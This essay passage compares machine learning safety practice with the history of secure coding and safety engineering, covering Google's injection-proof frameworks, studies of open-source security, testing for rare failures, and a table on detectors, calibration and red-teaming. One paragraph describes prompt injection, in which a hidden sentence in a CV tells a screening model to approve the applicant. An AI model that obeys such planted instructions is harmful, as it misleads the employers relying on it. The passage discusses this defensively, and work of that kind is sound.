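Evaluators who find a problem may also have no power to stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. The terms that Transluce has published don't let it delay a model. It can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's full report, so it will be able to compare what Transluce found with what OpenAI did next. The public won't be able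 to do this for models that are still internal, which are the ones whose release a finding could still change.

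## How far the comparison with secure coding holds

The history of secure coding suggests an argument about what to do for machine learning:

1. Developers left secure coding tools unused mainly because the tools fitted badly into their work.
2. When companies changed that, more developers used the tools and software had fewer vulnerabilities.
3. Machine learning safety techniques face the same conditions.
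4. So the same changes will get engineers to use safety techniques, and will reduce harm.

The comparison gets the history of secure coding roughly right, though it leaves out how little say developers had in the biggest successes. The argument for applying that history to models is much weaker.

### The case for the comparison

Security engineers long ago stopped trying to make software perfect. Proving that a program has no exploitable errors often takes more work than writing it, so companies rarely try. Instead, they review the design, work out who might attack the software, pay people to break in, and prepare for the attacks that succeed anyway. In *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle*, Galinkin (2022) argues that AI developers face the same problem, because fairness is hard to compute and no single standard suits every system, and that they should follow the same process.

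The routine includes planning for failure, which AI developers often overlook. Before launch, a team should decide what it will do if it has to withdraw the system. A court could let judges sentence without the software, for example, while a website might keep a mildly biased image-cropping tool running during repairs.

Galinkin acknowledges that the proposal assumes harms can be identified and fixed, and that the company wants to fix them and has people with the skills to do it. Galinkin concedes that most organisations lack those skills. The doubts about whether companies have an incentive to fix harms, and whether a fix exists, are at least as serious.

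*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses the comparison to criticise current AI safety work. Companies usually build a language model first and then train it to refuse harmful requests, but security engineers have learned that protection added late tends to leave gaps. Decades of defences for C and C++ failed to end memory attacks, while a memory-safe language prevents nearly all the errors behind them. The paper argues that developers should design models for safety from the start. But Android's developers could switch to a memory-safe language that already existed, whereas the alternatives for models are still research proposals.

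The comparison with secure coding is almost literal for the software around a model. *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that models run on ordinary networked computers and predicts that attackers will get in through those conventional parts. Microsoft's red team found such a weakness in the AI video service that used outdated software.

### Persuading developers or taking away the choice

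*Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, which describes a decade of work by Google's security engineers, reports that developer training and tools that look for errors afterwards had not stopped the common kinds of vulnerability.

In SQL injection, a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, and the visitor types something that the database treats as part of the command. The usual advice was to clean the text every time. If an application has to do this in 500 places and its developers get each one right 99.5% of the time, the chance that they get all 500 right is 0.995^500, or about 8%.

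Google changed the database interface to accept only a special type of text, which a program can build only from trusted pieces, such as text the programmer wrote. If a developer pastes a visitor's text into a command, the program won't compile, even if the developer has never heard of SQL injection.

Google made a similar change to prevent cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser. It used to find tens of these vulnerabilities a year in each large application, such as Gmail. After the change, the number fell to the low single digits across all the applications built on the new frameworks. Google reported these figures itself and had no comparison group, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

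A small team chose the security tool for thousands of developers, most of whom probably never thought about it, so "adopted" is an odd word for what those developers did. With Facebook's Infer and Google's Tricorder, by contrast, developers still read each warning and decided what to do. Better timing and clearer messages explain much of those tools' success, but SQL injection nearly disappeared from Google's code because developers no longer had a dangerous option to choose.

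Attributing low adoption mainly to badly fitting tools also gives too little weight to managers. *Security Mindset*, a forum post drawing on more than 20 years in computer security, reports that leadership support was the most reliable predictor of an organisation's rate of security defects. One employer threatened to dismiss any developer who closed a security defect without fixing it. This is one person's recollection, but it agrees with Witschey and colleagues' survey, in which superiors' expectations were among the best predictors of tool use.

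Incentives still matter when engineers no longer have a choice, but they are the incentives of whoever controls the tools. Those people have to pay for the new interface and overrule the teams that preferred the old one.

Even in software, the same security engineer could find ways to make only about 80% of web application vulnerabilities impossible. The solutions often forbade something, such as direct access to memory, and the engineer doubted that AI researchers would accept similar restrictions.

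### Whether the practices made software safer

Studies of open-source projects offer a broader test than one company's records, but their results are less clear. In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) used Scorecard, a program that rates a project's security practices from 0 to 10. Packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities. Their models of individual practices explained only 9% to 12% of the variation, so other factors mattered. One may be that people look harder for errors in popular, well-run projects.

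Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, repeated the work on 146,951 JavaScript projects. They counted only vulnerabilities that were still open, including those in packages a project relied on, and adjusted for each project's age, size and popularity. They matched projects with above-average scores to similar ones with lower scores. The higher-scoring projects had about 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities but took about 75 days longer to replace vulnerable packages, a delay that is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were simply more secure.

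The new result is more believable than the old one, but it doesn't show that the practices prevented the vulnerabilities. The five practices most closely linked to the vulnerability count included declaring a licence, which can't prevent memory errors, but not static analysis. Careful maintainers probably both add licences and fix vulnerabilities, so the score may partly measure how careful the maintainers are. Scorecard's standard overall score also includes a check for unfixed vulnerabilities, so part of the link may be built into the score.

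The strongest evidence of a fall in vulnerabilities comes from companies that removed a dangerous option and kept records, as Google did. The evidence that a project becomes safer as it adds more recommended practices is much weaker.

### Flaws in code and failures of a model

In one month in 2026, Mozilla used AI models to find and fix 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser, according to Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*. Mozilla could fix them because a bug is in a particular piece of code. A developer can confirm the bug, change the code, and add a test that fails if the bug returns.

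When the X-ray program marked an infant's thymus as disease, there was no faulty line of code to correct. Its makers could retrain it on children's images and measure whether such errors became rarer, but they couldn't promise that the next infant would get the right result. Retraining might also make the program worse on other patients, as the startup with the dog videos discovered.

Testing can show that failures are rare, but it takes far more testing to show that they are extremely rare. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) gives one death in 100 million hours as an example of an acceptable risk. If deaths occur at a constant rate r per hour, the chance of none in n hours is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than r, engineers need about 3/r hours without a death, or 300 million hours here. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running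 day and night would take 34 years. If the engineers retrained the model during that time, much of the evidence would be about a system no longer in use.

Software engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by proving properties of the code itself. Google's check on database commands covers every visitor and every input, including those nobody tested. But according to the National Academies, methods for proving properties of neural networks can only handle networks orders of magnitude smaller than the best perception models.

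The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned against the popular comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, one of its technical directors, explains that a database handles commands and data differently, so a developer can separate them. A language model receives a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, regardless of who wrote them. A job applicant could hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model might follow the instruction. Training can make this less likely, but David C argues that it may never be possible to rule it out.

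The same article still takes its remedy from security engineering. A model that reads a stranger's email should have only the permissions the stranger would have. Then it matters much less whether the email tricks the model, because the model can't do much. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The AI Safety Paradox* argues more generally that security engineers build systems to withstand the mistakes they expect people to make, and it treats AI as another source of mistakes.

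The most useful lesson from secure coding is probably to remove dangerous options. Google removed one for its developers, and a downstream developer can limit what a model is able to do without access to its weights. Most of the open-source agents that Dai and colleagues examined already had some restriction of this kind. But restricting actions doesn't help when a program's only output is a diagnosis, because the harm comes from the wrong answer itself.

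### Proof, suppliers and the pace of change

Developers can check a static analysis tool's warnings against the code, so they can judge from individual warnings whether the tool is useful, even if nobody has measured its effect on break-ins. An out-of-distribution detector's flags are harder to check. Engineers also can't turn to published evidence from systems in use, since the National Academies call the evaluation of whole systems that contain machine learning "largely a green field".

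Facebook's developers ignored a list of mostly real errors, so the company was right to look for a better way of presenting them. But a team that ignores a machine learning technique may be waiting for evidence that doesn't exist yet, which makes it harder to blame the engineers for not using it.

Many products now depend on models from a few suppliers, so one supplier could protect many products at once by setting good defaults, much as Google's framework team did. But a model supplier has less reason to do so. Google's framework team and its application developers worked for the same company, which would have suffered from a break-in. A model supplier suffers little when a hospital's product gives a wrong answer, and may lose customers if its safeguards block too many requests.

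Models also change faster than most software tools. Suppose it takes four weeks to fit and test a detector for a particular model. Over five years, a team that changes models every six months would spend 40 weeks on this work, compared with four weeks for a team that keeps the same model. Recalibrating a classifier is much quicker, and a rule that an agent must ask before deleting files doesn't depend on the model at all. Engineers who frequently change models often have good reason to prefer safeguards outside the model.

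Secure coding practices can be slow to spread. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, the method several freelancers used for passwords, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it as late as 2020, according to *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). If a safeguard took that long to reach language models, many generations of models would be released without it.

### Aviation and medical devices as a rival comparison

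Some researchers would rather learn from the engineers who made aircraft and medical devices safer. As Dietterich outlines the method, these engineers first define the conditions in which a system will operate. They break these into scenarios, look for hazards in each, decide what risk society will accept, and design and test the system to stay within that limit. Machine learning developers have traditionally trained on whatever data they could find, often collected for another purpose.

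In failure mode and effects analysis, a common tool, engineers list the ways each part could fail and score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and how hard it would be to notice. They multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. To use invented scores, an X-ray program reading an infant's image might get 7 for severity, 5 for likelihood and 8 for difficulty of noticing, which multiply to 280. An age rule that cut the likelihood score to 1 would reduce the result to 56. Using this analysis, the hospital would find the cheap rule before it considered buying a detector, but only if somebody on the team had thought of infants.

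Rismani, Shelby and colleagues showed 30 practitioners at six companies this method and a second one, which analyses how the people and machines in a system control each other (*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, 2022). The practitioners thought the methods could give useful structure to their work on social and ethical risks, but would be hard to fit into the fast pace of the industry. These were first impressions from people who mostly specialised in such risks, and only two of the 30 were engineers. The obstacles sound very like those in secure coding, so they seem to arise under either comparison.

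Aviation has only about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. But *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* points out that cutting the death rate a hundredfold took 50 years, and that an airline can judge a flight largely by whether it landed safely. A general-purpose model can fail in as many ways as it has uses. Dietterich, who favours the safety engineering approach, likewise says that general-purpose AI has no defined operating conditions except in narrow applications.

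The other big difference is that attackers try to cause security failures, and they keep trying until something works. In a crash test, "gravity doesn't learn or change its methods", as *Stop comparing safety and cybersecurity, they have very little in common* puts it. A filter that stops 99% of today's attacks may stop very few once attackers have studied it. But a detector that catches 99% of infants' X-rays should keep doing so while the scanners and patients stay much the same, because the shape of an infant's thymus doesn't change in response to the detector.

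Safety engineering is therefore the better guide to out-of-distribution detection and calibration in a product with a narrow purpose, such as X-ray software, while security is more useful for red-teaming a chatbot or an agent that strangers can reach. Neither field has much experience with products that anyone can use for almost anything.

### Whether wider use would reduce harm

The argument also has to assume that the techniques work. Suppose a serving platform turned on the worst detector from the base-rate example for 100 customers, each with 100,000 inputs a day. The technique would have reached every customer, but together they would get about 3 million false alarms a day.

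The same change would help calibration more. A library could fit the temperature automatically at the end of training, which would make most classifiers' scores more accurate with very little risk. For red-teaming, a platform could automatically run a set of attacks before each release, but it couldn't make a manager postpone the launch.

The table lists the four causes alongside the evidence that each technique works. The judgements are rough, particularly on awareness, which nobody has measured well for any of the three techniques.

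| | Out-of-distribution detection | Calibration | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Some barrier: practitioners found the term hard to understand | Unclear: long established, but no good survey | Small barrier: widely known since 2023 |
| Usability | Large barrier: the best detector varies by model, and thresholds are hard to set | Small barrier for classifiers: one number to fit; larger for generated text | Some barrier: easy to start, but good testing takes skill |
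| Incentives | Large barrier: reviews cost money now, and prevented errors are invisible | Probably the main barrier: accuracy scores don't reward it | Good reasons to test, weaker reasons to act on the results |
| Tooling | Some barrier: free libraries, but teams must supply data and handle alerts | Small barrier for classifiers; large where a supplier hides probabilities | Some barrier: free tools, but prompts rarely fit the product |
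| Proven effectiveness | Good for mistakes engineers can foresee; poor for unforeseen inputs that look familiar | Good on familiar data, with few examples needed; weaker when data change | Finds real failures; little public evidence of lasting repairs |
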